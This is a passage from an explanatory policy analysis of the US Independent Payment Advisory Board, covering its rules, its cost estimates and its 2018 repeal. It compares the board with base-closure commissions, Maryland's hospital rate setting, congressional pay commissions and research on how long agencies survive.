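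Members of Congress could rewrite the bill as long as their version saved at least as much. The same rule applied to any other bill that would change the board's recommendations, and the Senate could waive it only if three-fifths of its members, normally 60, voted to do so. Congress could therefore replace the board's cuts much more easily than it could cancel them. For example, a senator who wanted to protect dialysis centers would have had to find the savings elsewhere in Medicare.

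The president could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president who liked the board's plan therefore needed the support of only 34 senators to keep it.

Either chamber could set these rules aside, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures, as the 2010 law acknowledged. In January 2013 the House voted to ignore the rules for the next two years, and it did so again in 2015 and 2017. They still applied in the Senate, but the Congressional Research Service doubted that they would work smoothly there. The actuary would certify the savings in the board's own proposal, but the law did not say who would decide whether a senator's alternative saved enough.

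Congress also had one fast-track chance to end the process. A member had to introduce a resolution by February 1, 2017, using a title and a sentence that the law spelled out word for word. If the Senate Finance Committee did not act on it within 20 days, 30 senators could remove it from the committee, and floor debate was limited to 10 hours. By August 15, the resolution needed the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

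This shortcut required more votes in the House than an ordinary repeal bill, 261 (three-fifths of members) instead of at most 218. Its advantage was in the Senate, where party leaders and committees could not keep the resolution from being considered. Members of both parties introduced resolutions with the required wording, but none became law, and Congress repealed the board with an ordinary bill in February 2018.

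The law's wording may also have made the 2017 deadline far more important. The law listed two things that would stop the Secretary from carrying out a proposal: a law replacing it and, for cuts taking effect from 2020 on, the 2017 resolution. The U.S. Code joins the two with "and". Read literally, this means that if Congress missed its chance in 2017, it could not block those cuts by passing a replacement. The Congressional Research Service read the law as requiring only one of the two, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities also assumed that Congress could always substitute its own plan. The board never made a proposal, so no court had to settle the question.

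### If the board did not act

Opponents could not stop the process by keeping the board empty. If the board missed the January 15 deadline for any reason, the Health Secretary had ten days to write a proposal, and the president had two days to send it to Congress. The Secretary's proposal was subject to the same savings requirement and limits as the board's, and it would take effect on the same date.

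Senators who disliked the board therefore still had a reason to confirm its members. Rejecting them would have handed the decision to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whom the president could fire at any time. The House Committee on Ways and Means complained that this gave the executive branch too much power. The rule kept the cuts on schedule but didn't ensure that an independent body chose them. The law also had no further fallback, such as the across-the-board cut that CBO had suggested, in case the Secretary failed to produce a plan too.

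### How much would it have saved?

The chief actuary expected the board to save $24 billion from 2015 to 2019, well above CBO's estimate of $15.5 billion but only about 0.6 percent of the $3.9 trillion that Medicare was projected to spend. Even with the board at work, average spending per person was forecast to rise from $13,374 in 2015 to $15,749 in 2019.

Both estimates soon looked too high. In March 2011, CBO lowered its forecast of Medicare's growth and concluded that the board would save nothing through 2021. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities described the board as a backstop for the rest of the 2010 law, which was already holding down annual increases in Medicare's payment rates. If a later Congress had relaxed those limits, spending would have risen faster and the board might have had to step in.

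CBO counted repealing the board as a cost even when it did not expect spending growth to trigger cuts. It called the board a "one-sided bet" because the board could be told to cut spending but never to raise it. Suppose Medicare's growth is equally likely to be one percentage point above the target or one point below it. Average growth is on target, but the board would save 1 percent of spending in the first case and nothing in the second, so its expected savings are half a percent. In October 2017, using a more detailed version of this reasoning, CBO estimated that repeal would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending over ten years.

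The same logic affected CBO's estimates for other bills. A bill that raised payments to doctors or hospitals also made the trigger more likely to go off, so CBO included the board's possible response in its cost estimate. The Congressional Research Service noted this in 2017, when the board still had no members.

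## Why did Congress repeal the board before it ever met?

The most damaging charge against the board, that it was a "death panel", predates the board itself. On August 7, 2009, Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president the year before, wrote on Facebook that her parents and her baby, who has Down syndrome, would have to stand in front of a "death panel" of officials who would decide whether they deserved health care. The fact-checking site PolitiFact named the claim its lie of the year. The Senate did not pass a bill containing the board until that December, and the House's version of the health law never contained one, but opponents soon applied the phrase to the board. Even *Death Panels* (Fox 2014), a law review article defending the board, treats Palin's post as a description of it. Also in 2014, Senator Pat Roberts proposed abolishing the board in a "Four Rationers Repeal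 Act".

Oberlander (2017) notes in *Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities* that some Democrats who supported the health law were also wary of giving Congress's powers to an unelected board. In December 2009, Richard Neal, a Massachusetts Democrat, and 73 other House members from both parties wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi to oppose the board. On the day the House passed the health law, one of them, Phil Roe, a Republican doctor from Tennessee, filed a bill to repeal the board.

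### Years without members or money

Opponents had little hope of repealing the board while President Obama could veto the bill, so they began with smaller steps. In 2013, 2015 and 2017, for example, the House decided to ignore the fast-track procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Rules Committee said the procedure limited the House's freedom to decide how to handle a proposal or to repeal the board. Ignoring it let a House majority vote to cancel a year's cuts without finding equal savings elsewhere, but the House could not stop the cuts without the Senate.

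Congress also took back the board's money every year from 2012 to 2017, according to the House Committee on Ways and Means. *Failure to Launch* (Cost and Herzberg, 2017) notes that the Obama administration accepted a two-thirds cut in the board's funding as part of a 2014 budget deal.

Obama never nominated any members, probably because he saw little to gain from a fight over a board with no cuts to propose, especially since his own health secretary would do the board's job if the trigger for cuts was met. The usual explanation is that the board had nothing to do because the trigger had not been met. That is incomplete, because the law also required the board to send Congress an advisory report on Medicare in any year from 2014 on in which it did not have to propose cuts. Cost and Herzberg add that Senate Republicans had promised to block any nominees. That explains only part of it, since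 Democrats controlled the Senate until January 2015 and from November 2013 could confirm nominees by a simple majority.

### A lawsuit that came too early

In August 2010 two Arizona citizens and two members of Congress sued to overturn the health law. One of the citizens, Eric Novack, was an orthopedic surgeon who managed a practice that got 12.5 percent of its patient-care payments from Medicare. He argued that the board violated the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how far Congress can hand its lawmaking power to others. Courts normally uphold a delegation if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient. Novack's lawyers, from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the health law lacked one.

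The trial court disagreed and upheld the board. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit threw out that ruling in *Coons v. Lew* (2014) without deciding who was right. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered some harm or is about to, and judges call a case that comes too early "unripe". Novack argued that the board could cut his fees and that the prospect of cuts would disturb the market for medical care even before they happened. He also claimed he could sue simply because he was under the board's authority. The judges answered that the cuts depended on events that might never occur, that he had not yet shown any losses, and that the board had no authority over him or his practice and could affect his income only indirectly.

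They also wrote that the board could not recommend lower payment rates until 2019. This seems to be a misreading, because the clause they cited protected only certain providers, such as hospitals, and not doctors. It probably did not affect the result, since the trigger had not been met.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers said they were in a "holding pattern" and would sue again once the board acted, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Court Declines Medicare Payment Board Challenge*. The board never acted, so the case never settled the constitutional question.

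### The votes

In 2017 Democrats had a new reason to worry about the board. Because it had no members, President Donald Trump's health secretary would have written the cuts if the trigger was met, and Medicare's trustees had been forecasting since 2015 that it would be met in 2017. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a repeal bill called the Protecting Medicare from Executive Action Act. In the House, Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat and a doctor, joined Roe in sponsoring another.

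In July the actuary found that Medicare's growth was below the target, and the trustees now expected the first trigger in 2021. The Congressional Record's *Protecting Seniors' Access to Medicare Act of 2017* (2017) shows Sander Levin, a Michigan Democrat, citing this to urge colleagues who had backed the bill to change their minds. But on November 2 the House voted 307–111 for repeal. Every Republican who voted supported the bill, as did 76 Democrats, many more than the 45 who had cosponsored it.

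Neal, by then the senior Democrat on the Ways and Means Committee, voted to keep the board, although he had signed the letter against it in 2009. In a statement attached to the committee's report, he rejected the claim that the board would ration care and complained that Republicans had not explained how they would pay for repeal.

Members of both parties described the board loosely in the debate. Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, said that few people knew the 15 unelected bureaucrats with the authority to cut Medicare, though the board had no members. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that Congress would have the final say on approving the board's recommendations, though they would have taken effect without its approval.

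The Senate never passed the separate repeal bill, as Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, had predicted. Congress instead put the repeal into the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018, which also raised the limits on military and domestic spending and suspended the debt limit. The Senate passed the act 71–28 and the House passed it 240–186 early on February 9.

Those votes were on the whole budget bill, so they don't show what members thought of the board. The November vote is much better evidence for the House. For the Senate, there is a claim from Mary Grealy, who led a lobbying group of health care chief executives. She told a House subcommittee that a majority of senators had cosponsored at least one bill or resolution to get rid of the board (Grealy, 2017, *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*).

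### The cost of repeal

CBO expected repeal to cost $17.5 billion, all of it between 2022 and 2027. The board was a "one-sided bet" that could lower spending but never raise it, so an estimate based only on the most likely growth rate would have missed some of the savings.

In CBO's most likely forecast, the board's process would lead to cuts in 2023, 2025 and 2027, saving $15 billion in total. When CBO instead averaged over the range of possible growth rates, the expected savings rose to $17.5 billion, including $800 million for 2022, when the most likely forecast had no cuts. Before 2022, the expected savings were so small that CBO rounded them to zero.

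Medicare's trustees expected the board to first slow Medicare's growth in 2023, by only 0.002 percent, and to have similarly small effects in six later years.

Supporters of repeal emphasized that CBO called its own estimate "extremely uncertain". Brady (2017), in *CBO's "Extremely Uncertain" Score of IPAB Shouldn't Impede Repeal*, argued that Congress should treat the figure with skepticism. But uncertainty is not a good reason to count the cost as zero. The true cost could have been anywhere from zero to well above $17.5 billion, and by CBO's reasoning it could not have been negative.

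Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, argued that Congress did not need to make up for the lost savings because the board had never spent any money or been told to find any. Democrats replied that this was a strange time to stop worrying about the deficit. That same day, Republicans had released a tax bill that would add $1.5 trillion to the debt. Levin also pointed out that the House's 2015 repeal bill had included a way to pay for it. CBO's estimate of the cost was then only $7.1 billion.

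### The case for the board

The board's defenders saw it as a way for Congress to restrain itself. The economist Henry Aaron (2011), in *Congress's "Good Deed"*, compared it with the Federal Reserve. Congress knew that politicians would sometimes fail to resist using monetary policy for political ends, so it left itself little power to interfere short of repealing the law. Aaron thought Congress might have shown the same wisdom about Medicare, where legislators had often pressed administrators over which treatments to cover and had passed laws to get their way. But he warned that the board first had to survive. He quoted the health policy scholar Harold Pollack, who had observed that experts in both parties wanted Congress to stop micromanaging Medicare, while legislators in both parties knew such a board would reduce their influence.

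Fox defends the board on legal grounds. She finds nothing in the statute that resembles a panel judging individual patients. The more serious worry was that low fees would drive doctors out of Medicare. Fox thinks cuts deep enough to do that would probably have broken the law's ban on restricting benefits, because they would reduce patients' access to care. However, the law also barred courts from reviewing how the health secretary carried out the board's proposals, so it is unclear who would have enforced this reading.

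Fox hoped that the board would do more than cut fees. Companies have an incentive to sell a new drug or device to as many patients as possible, and she wanted the board to refuse to pay for innovations without a significant benefit. That would have given companies a reason to find out which patients a treatment helps. It might have been good policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on restricting benefits, and opponents would surely have called it rationing.

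Other defenders made a more modest case. Ron Kind, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the House that the board kept pressure on Congress to act if spending grew too fast. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Independent Payment Advisory Board Will Help Reduce Health Costs* warned that repeal could lead to more drastic measures later.

### Why it had so few friends

Partisanship explains the early attacks on the board better than it explains the final vote. Republicans had been trying to repeal the whole health law for seven years, and after they failed again in 2017, Pallone accused them of repealing it piece by piece. They also objected to this board in particular. Cost and Herzberg point out that it could adjust what Medicare paid but could not consider replacing guaranteed benefits with a fixed contribution toward each person's insurance, as many Republicans wanted. If the board had controlled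 spending, that change would have seemed less necessary.

But Republican leaders did not treat repealing the board as a priority. They left it out of both the bill Obama vetoed, which would have undone much of the health law, and their main repeal bill in 2017. Partisanship also can't explain why 76 Democrats voted with them to repeal the board.

Lobbying by health care providers is a more obvious possible reason. In July 2017 nearly 800 organizations signed a letter asking Congress to repeal the board. They included the American Medical Association, drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly, dozens of state medical societies and many patients' groups. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, had not called for repeal, but its North Carolina branch signed. The signers expected the board to cut fees instead of attempting longer-term reforms, and warned that more doctors would then turn Medicare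 patients away. According to Cost and Herzberg, the health industry spent $500 million on lobbying in 2016 and another $100 million on congressional elections, though these totals cover all the industry's issues.

This was a big campaign against cuts that official forecasters expected to be small and several years away. Providers probably worried less about the forecast than about a permanent power to cut their payments, which would matter a great deal if growth in Medicare spending sped up again. Lobbying cannot fully explain the repeal, though, because many of these groups opposed the board from the beginning and failed to stop Congress from creating it.

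The lobbyists also appealed to legislators' desire to keep control of Medicare. The letter's signers complained that the board would infringe on the "prerogatives" of Congress, and Grealy told the subcommittee that it would not matter how well qualified the members were. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the resistance came from legislators themselves. Spatz, in *Health Affairs* in 2018, credited both a belief that Congress should not delegate its power over Medicare and "a massive political force that reinforced that belief".

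Some evidence suggests that the belief was sincere. The 74 members wrote to Pelosi in 2009, years before the board could have cut anybody's payments. Ruiz objected that voters could not hold the board accountable, and that a health secretary from either party could make the cuts alone if the board failed to act. That fallback gave each party a reason to fear what the other might do with the power. But Neal's vote to keep the board suggests that, for at least some members, the principle mattered less than other considerations.

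Cost and Herzberg blame the board's design. Military base closures hurt only a few districts, so most members of Congress are happy to let the closure commission's list go through. But every district has doctors, and most have nursing homes and dialysis centers. Payment cuts would have led local providers to complain to nearly every member, giving nearly all of them a reason to oppose the board. This fits the size of the House majority for repeal. Cost and Herzberg are less convincing when they say opponents could stop the board mainly by refusing to fill its seats, since the health secretary would still have had to make the cuts.

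A Cato Institute article had predicted that the board would be a "paper tiger" because politicians would overrule it whenever its decisions were unpopular. The article's main evidence is the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on medical screening. In 2009 the task force stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. Congress and the Obama administration responded by requiring government health programs to cover them, and the administration later required private insurers to do so without a deductible. In 2011 the task force advised against a common test for prostate cancer, and politicians made sure that Medicare kept paying for it.

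These cases are an imperfect guide to what would have happened to the board, because overriding its proposals would have been harder than ignoring the task force's advice, and the board was not supposed to restrict benefits. But the article also predicted that legal protections would not stop Congress from abolishing the board once it caused an outcry. Congress abolished it before it had made any decisions.

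The board's trigger was never met, so by 2018 nobody had gained anything from the board that they would miss if Congress abolished it. Opponents could warn that doctors would leave Medicare, while defenders could cite only an estimate of savings in the 2020s. The Federal Reserve is in a much stronger position because it makes decisions regularly and many banks and investors want it to keep prices stable.

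The board probably wouldn't have gained much support by acting. McDonough (2017), another defender, observed that most ways of controlling health costs are unpopular once people see the details. Lower Medicare spending would have helped taxpayers, but each only slightly. Employers pay for much of the country's private health insurance and might have welcomed a tougher Medicare, but several chambers of commerce signed the letter against the board. The signers feared that providers would make up for lower Medicare payments by charging private patients more.

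The history of an older formula, the Sustainable Growth Rate, supports this view. Congress created it in 1997 to cut doctors' fees automatically if spending grew too fast. After a 4.8 percent cut in 2002 drew complaints from doctors and patients, Congress kept canceling further cuts. By the time the health law passed, the canceled cuts had built up to more than 20 percent. Congress abolished the formula in 2015.

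Oberlander argues that the board was bound to fail partly because Medicare and American politics lacked the conditions an independent board needs. He also thinks its supporters were wrong to blame high Medicare spending on Congress's failure to act. He has a point, because the 2010 law itself slowed the growth of many providers' payment rates, and Medicare's growth then stayed below the board's target for years without the board's help. Grealy went further and cited the 2015 law on doctors' fees as proof that Congress could be trusted to run Medicare. But that law canceled cuts that Congress had been unwilling to carry out, the kind of behavior the board was meant to prevent.

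## Which bodies have kept binding powers, and why?

Congress has sometimes let an independent body make painful decisions and then left those decisions alone. Between 1988 and 2005, a series of commissions picked about 120 major military bases to close, and Congress never voted down a list. But a similar commission for veterans' hospitals never got any members. Maryland has let a commission set hospital prices since the 1970s, though most other states that regulated hospital prices later stopped.

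### Military bases

Congress created the first base-closure commission in 1988, after blocking nearly all closures for over a decade. The defense secretary chose its members, and the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* notes that the commission's choices drew complaints of partisanship. Under a 1990 law, the president nominated the members of later commissions and the Senate confirmed them. Three more rounds of closures followed in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and a final one in 2005.

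The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes a process that changed little between rounds. These were the steps in 2005:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The defense secretary listed bases to close, using set criteria and a plan for the future size of the armed forces |
| 2 | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the data |
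| 3 | The commission could change the list where it departed from the criteria or the plan |
| 4 | The president accepted the whole list or sent it back to the commission |
| 5 | Congress had 45 days, not counting long recesses, to reject the whole list; otherwise it took effect |
| 6 | The Defense Department had two years to start the closures and six to finish them |

Neither the president nor Congress could remove individual bases from the list. A member who wanted to save one had to persuade colleagues to keep all the others open too, including colleagues whose districts had no bases on the list. Congress also needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to reject the list, and the president had just approved it. IPAB's rules were looser in one respect, because Congress could have rewritten the board's plan as long as the new version saved as much.

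Members of Congress whose districts stood to lose bases could still oppose the closures publicly. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law set deadlines for committees handling a resolution to reject the list, so they could not block it by delaying. Representative Ray LaHood introduced such a resolution in September 2005, five days after President Bush sent the list to Congress. The House Armed Services Committee recommended that the House defeat it, and the closures went ahead.

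EPA's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013), a table published by the Environmental Protection Agency, gives the number of major closures in each round, along with their cost and the savings expected from all the round's changes:

| Round | Major closures | One-time cost | Yearly savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1991 | 26 | $5.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1993 | 28 | $7.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
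| 1995 | 27 | $6.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2005 (as recommended) | 25 | $22.8 billion | $4.4 billion |

GAO reported in 2005 that the first four rounds had produced net savings of about $29 billion (*GAO's Military Base Closures*). The last round did less well. The commission expected it to save around $4.2 billion a year, according to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures*, but a later GAO review put the figure at $3.8 billion. The Defense Department closed 24 major bases in that round, but it could not document how far it had cut its stock of buildings or moved out of leased space, both of which it had said it would do.

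The first four rounds cost about $3 for each dollar of yearly savings, while the 2005 round was planned to cost more than $5. Its actual costs were higher than expected. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) gives this as one of the main reasons Congress has not authorized another round, along with fear of damage to local economies. The group, which wants more closures, estimates that the five rounds now save $13.8 billion a year.

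The Defense Department requested another round for 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures* (2013), but Congress did not agree and had still not authorized a new round by May 2025.

Base closure is only a partial success for delegation. Congress left each list intact, but it gave the commissions only temporary grants of authority, the last of which expired in April 2006. Members who wanted no more closures could let the authority lapse, whereas opponents of IPAB, a permanent board, had to pass a repeal.

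### Veterans' hospitals

In 2018 Congress tried much the same approach with the medical centers of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA would propose changes, a nine-member Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission would make final recommendations, and the president would decide whether to approve them. The VA's preliminary list called for closing or rebuilding 35 medical centers in 21 states, according to the American Legion's *Senators announce they will block AIR Commission*.

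President Biden nominated all nine members of the commission, but the Senate had to confirm them. On June 27, 2022, twelve senators announced that they opposed letting the process go forward. In a joint statement, which the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee published as *Tester, Manchin, Rounds, Colleagues Statement on Bipartisan Opposition*, they declared that this was the end of the commission. Jon Tester, the committee's chairman, was listed first.

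Seven of the twelve were Democrats and five were Republicans. Five states had both senators on the list, and in three of those the two came from different parties. This looks much more like senators defending local hospitals than a party dispute. The senators argued that the commission would leave veterans worse off. They also said the VA could modernize without it, according to Marine Corps Times' *VA's hospital closure commission won't move ahead after senators vow to block* (2022). Supporters of the commission replied that many VA buildings were empty or badly out of date, and that this might be the only chance to deal with them.

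The senators could win by waiting, because the commission could not recommend anything without members. Audacy's *Senators block VA's recommendations to close dozens of its medical centers* explained that the process would end if the president had not approved a set of recommendations by March 30, 2023. IPAB's designers had prevented this tactic by giving the board's job to the health secretary if its seats were empty. The veterans' commission had no such substitute, so twelve senators could stop the process without a vote. Under the base closure rules, that would have taken large majorities of both chambers.

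Those rules can't fully explain the difference, because from 1991 on the Senate had to confirm the base closure commissioners too. Timing probably mattered. When Congress passed the 1988 law, nobody knew which bases the commission would choose. By June 2022 the VA's list was public and included 21 states, so 42 senators could check which hospitals in their own states were on it before deciding whether to confirm anyone.

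Closing a hospital may also be harder to defend than closing a military base. The Defense Department wanted to close bases it considered surplus, and the closures mostly hurt nearby workers and businesses. Closing a VA hospital also affects the veterans treated there, and veterans live in every state.

### Hospital prices

Hospital rate setting, in which a public or private body decides in advance what hospitals may charge, spread quickly in the 1970s. Bauer, in *Hospital Rate Setting*, counted two programs in 1970 and 27 in 1975, most of them run by state governments or by Blue Cross insurance plans. By 1980 about 30 states had some form of control over hospitals' rates or budgets. By 1995 only six still had mandatory controls: Florida, Maine, Maryland, New York, Rhode Island and West Virginia. These figures come from NASHP's *The Decline of State-Based Hospital Rate Setting* (1995), which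 recalls that experts had once seen rate setting as the main way to control health costs. (NASHP is the National Academy for State Health Policy.)

Researchers who reviewed the evidence at the time mostly found that mandatory programs had held down hospital costs, so poor results don't adequately explain so many repeals. Some programs were badly designed, and The Source on Healthcare's *U.S. State-Based Hospital Rate Setting* (2025) contrasts the relative success of Maryland and of Rochester, New York, with the failure of Washington State's system. But even effective programs had opponents. Hospitals wanted higher prices, and insurers that thought they could negotiate a discount had little reason to want the state to set one price for everybody.

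Maryland's commission sets hospital prices for all payers, including Medicare. Pope (2019) argues that the system survives because it brings the state's hospitals an extra $2 billion a year from Medicare. This gives the hospitals an unusual reason to support their regulator, because they could lose that money if the legislature abolished the commission. Most of the federal taxpayers who provide the money live in other states and can't vote in Maryland.

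Pope opposes rate setting and sees the arrangement as protectionism, so he has no reason to look for more flattering explanations. The commission may also have been better run than its counterparts elsewhere. But good management alone would not make hospitals want a body that limits their prices, and $2 billion a year in federal money might. The money also gives Maryland's politicians a reason to protect the commission, whatever they think of regulation. The arrangement is vulnerable because the federal government could decide to stop paying.

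IPAB had nothing similar to offer, so no group of providers had a reason to fear its repeal.

### Congress's own pay

Members of Congress also tried to delegate decisions about their own pay, which embarrassed them. A 1967 law created a commission that met every four years to recommend salaries for members, judges and senior officials. The president then sent Congress his own proposal. By the late 1980s, the proposal took effect unless both chambers passed a resolution against it within 30 days and the resolution became law.

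In 1987, President Reagan proposed raising the pay of members of Congress by 15.6 percent, from $77,400 to $89,500. The Senate voted against the raise before the 30-day deadline, but the House did so on February 4, a day late, so the raise took effect anyway (Dwyer 2004, *Salaries of Members of Congress*). Opponents sued, arguing that the 30 days had started a day later, when Congress convened, but they lost.

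The next commission made a more ambitious proposal, to pay members of Congress $135,000. It noted that inflation would soon have cut the buying power of top officials' pay by 35 percent over two decades, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Reagan endorsed the proposal in January 1989, and the 50.8 percent raise would take effect on February 8 unless Congress stopped it.

The raise angered voters. Even with a ban on the fees that interest groups paid members for speeches, 82 percent of respondents in a Gallup poll opposed it and 15 percent supported it (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989)). Only 20 percent knew what members already earned. The House could have let the deadline pass again, but on February 6 it voted 238 to 88 against adjourning. The next day the House rejected the raise by 380 to 48 and the Senate by 94 to 6. President George H. W. Bush had supported the raise, but he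 signed the resolution that blocked it.

Supporters of the raise claimed that many members who opposed it in public privately hoped it would survive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay Hike Killed in Decisive Votes*. If so, the automatic date had given those members what they wanted, but they still could not use it. Letting a decision stand protects legislators from blame only if voters accept that somebody else made it, and here the legislators who stood to benefit also had the power to stop the raise. Craig James, a Florida Republican, told the House that allowing the raise without a vote would have been an "ethical atrocity" (Los Angeles Times (1989)).

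In November 1989 Congress replaced the commission with a weaker one. Both chambers now had to approve by recorded vote any resulting raise, and members had to face an election before receiving it. Congress later withdrew the new commission's funding, and as of 2025 the commission had never met, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress*.

The same 1989 law gave House members a large raise, packaged with ethics reforms. Together with an annual adjustment, it brought their pay to about $125,000 by January 1991. The combined increase was more than three-quarters of the one Congress had voted down two years earlier. In this case, legislators made the unpopular decision themselves once they had something to offer voters in return.

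Congress kept a second automatic system, which gives members a small annual raise tied to private-sector wages unless they block it. They have blocked it often, including five times between 1994 and 1999. *Salary in the United States House of Representatives* (Clerk of the House, 2026) lists members' base pay as $174,000.

### How long do insulated agencies last?

Government agencies end more often than political scientists once believed, when they thought agencies almost never died. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US federal agencies created after the Second World War and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, were gone by the end of 1997. That count excludes agencies that only changed their name or moved whole to another department. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but he left out those that both started and ended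 between 1923 and 1973.

An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 percent higher if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Both conditions held when Congress repealed IPAB in 2018.

Two years later, Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether insulation helps. He looked at features that limit a president's control, such as fixed terms for an agency's leaders, limits on how many of them can belong to one party, and exemption from the White House's review of agency budgets. His main model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifetime in years:

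ln(lifetime) = 2.26 + 0.49 × statute + 0.43 × fixed terms + 1.16 × party balance + 1.41 × budget exemption − 0.69 × commission + other factors + chance

Each feature counts as 1 if the agency has it and 0 if not. Because the model uses logarithms, each feature multiplies the typical lifetime instead of adding a set number of years. Fixed terms, for example, multiply it by e^0.43, or about 1.5.

| Feature | Typical lifetime multiplied by | Chance of surviving 50 years |
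|---|---|---|
| Created by statute instead of executive action | 1.6 | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Fixed terms | 1.5 | About 35%, against 25% without |
| Party balance | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
| Exempt from White House budget review | 4.1 | Almost 60%, against 20% without |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | About a third as high |

Commissions are therefore fragile unless they have other protections. With the other factors set to zero, the model gives a typical lifetime of 16 years for an agency created by statute with a single head and none of these protections. A commission with fixed terms but no required balance between the parties, which was IPAB's structure, has a typical lifetime of only 12 years. If the law also requires party balance, the figure rises to about 38 years.

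These estimates are rough because only 59 of the agencies had leaders with fixed terms and only 23 had party balance. Within the margin of error, fixed terms might shorten an agency's life slightly or nearly triple it.

A bigger problem is that Lewis measured insulation from the president. He thinks insulated agencies last longer because presidents cannot pull them away from what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. He assumed this link because he could not measure each agency's policies. IPAB and the base closure commissions were supposed to do things that Congress found hard to do itself. Protecting such a body from the president would not make Congress more willing to keep it.

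Congress also did not assign these protections at random. It may have given them to agencies that already had strong supporters, and those supporters may have kept the agencies alive. Lewis's results held up when he accounted for the type of work an agency did and the political situation when it began. But he had no measure of interest-group support, which seems to have mattered a great deal in Maryland.

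The results also depend on what counts as the end of an agency. Libgober (2020) argues that how durable agencies appear depends largely on whether an agency counts as ended when the same staff do the same work under a new name. The opposite case matters more for binding powers, because an agency that loses its main power but keeps its name and offices would count as a survivor in Lewis's data.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. They argued that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is incompetent or disobedient, because the evidence comes from rare failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they are fairly sure. Carpenter and Lewis therefore expected the risk to start low, rise and then fall, whereas an older theory held that it was highest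 for new agencies and fell as they gained supporters.

In Carpenter and Lewis's data on 395 federal agencies, 227 of which had ended, the risk of ending peaked between five and twelve years after an agency's creation, depending on the statistical model. Congress repealed IPAB within that range, just under eight years after creating it, but Carpenter and Lewis's explanation doesn't fit the case well because the board had done nothing that anyone could learn from. They compared agencies by how the government created them, but did not otherwise test whether insulated agencies follow a different path.

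British evidence suggests that politics matters even more. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the UK's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with heavy media coverage. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

### What goes with survival

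| Body | Who stood to lose | Who had a reason to defend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure commissions | Communities near the chosen bases | The Defense Department | Every list took effect; no round since 2005 |
| Veterans' facilities commission | Patients and staff in at least 21 states | Few organized groups | Never had members |
| Maryland's hospital commission | Payers facing higher prices, including Medicare | The state's hospitals | Still sets prices |
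| Congressional pay commission | Taxpayers, very slightly | Members, who were afraid to | Congress replaced it in 1989 |
| IPAB | Medicare providers nearly everywhere | Few organized groups | Repealed without ever having members |

Having decisions take effect automatically does not seem to be enough to protect a body's powers. The base closure lists, the pay raises and IPAB's proposals were all set to take effect unless Congress acted, but the results were very different. Congress needed only a week to stop the 1989 raise once voters were angry enough. Fixed terms and protection from firing don't explain the difference well either. IPAB's members would have had both, while the base closure commissions were temporary bodies that did their job and disbanded.

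A powerful defender seems to help more. Maryland's hospitals would lose money if their commission disappeared, and banks and investors have a stake in the Federal Reserve. But a powerful defender isn't always enough, since the Defense Department has failed to get another round of base closures.

Expert bodies also seem more likely to keep their powers if the losses fall on a minority of legislators at any one time, as Cost and Herzberg argued when they compared base closures with IPAB. This explains the veterans' commission much less well. Most states were not on the VA's preliminary list, but a minority of legislators could still block the commission because the process could not start without the Senate's cooperation.

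Performing well appears to do surprisingly little to protect a body's powers. Congress stopped authorizing base closures even though earlier ones had saved tens of billions of dollars, states dropped price controls that had slowed hospital costs, and British ministers paid little attention to whether agencies met their targets. A body may need good results to win supporters, but taxpayers who each save a few dollars rarely organize to defend it.

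These patterns are drawn from five bodies, or six with the Federal Reserve, which differ in so many ways that one more case could overturn most of the patterns. These bodies are also among the best-known examples. Lesser-known bodies that have set prices or standards for decades might have survived for different reasons.

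## How do politicians take power back without abolishing the body?

Congress had to pass a law to get rid of IPAB. Politicians who dislike an expert body's decisions usually have easier options, many of which leave its name, staff and offices in place. They can take over setting the number that its decisions depend on, cut its budget, threaten it or replace its members.

### Taking over the key number

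The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The NHS has to pay for the ones NICE approves, normally within three months. Ministers cannot tell NICE which medicines to approve, but since March 2026 they have been able to set its cost-effectiveness threshold, roughly the most it will let the NHS pay for an extra year of healthy life.

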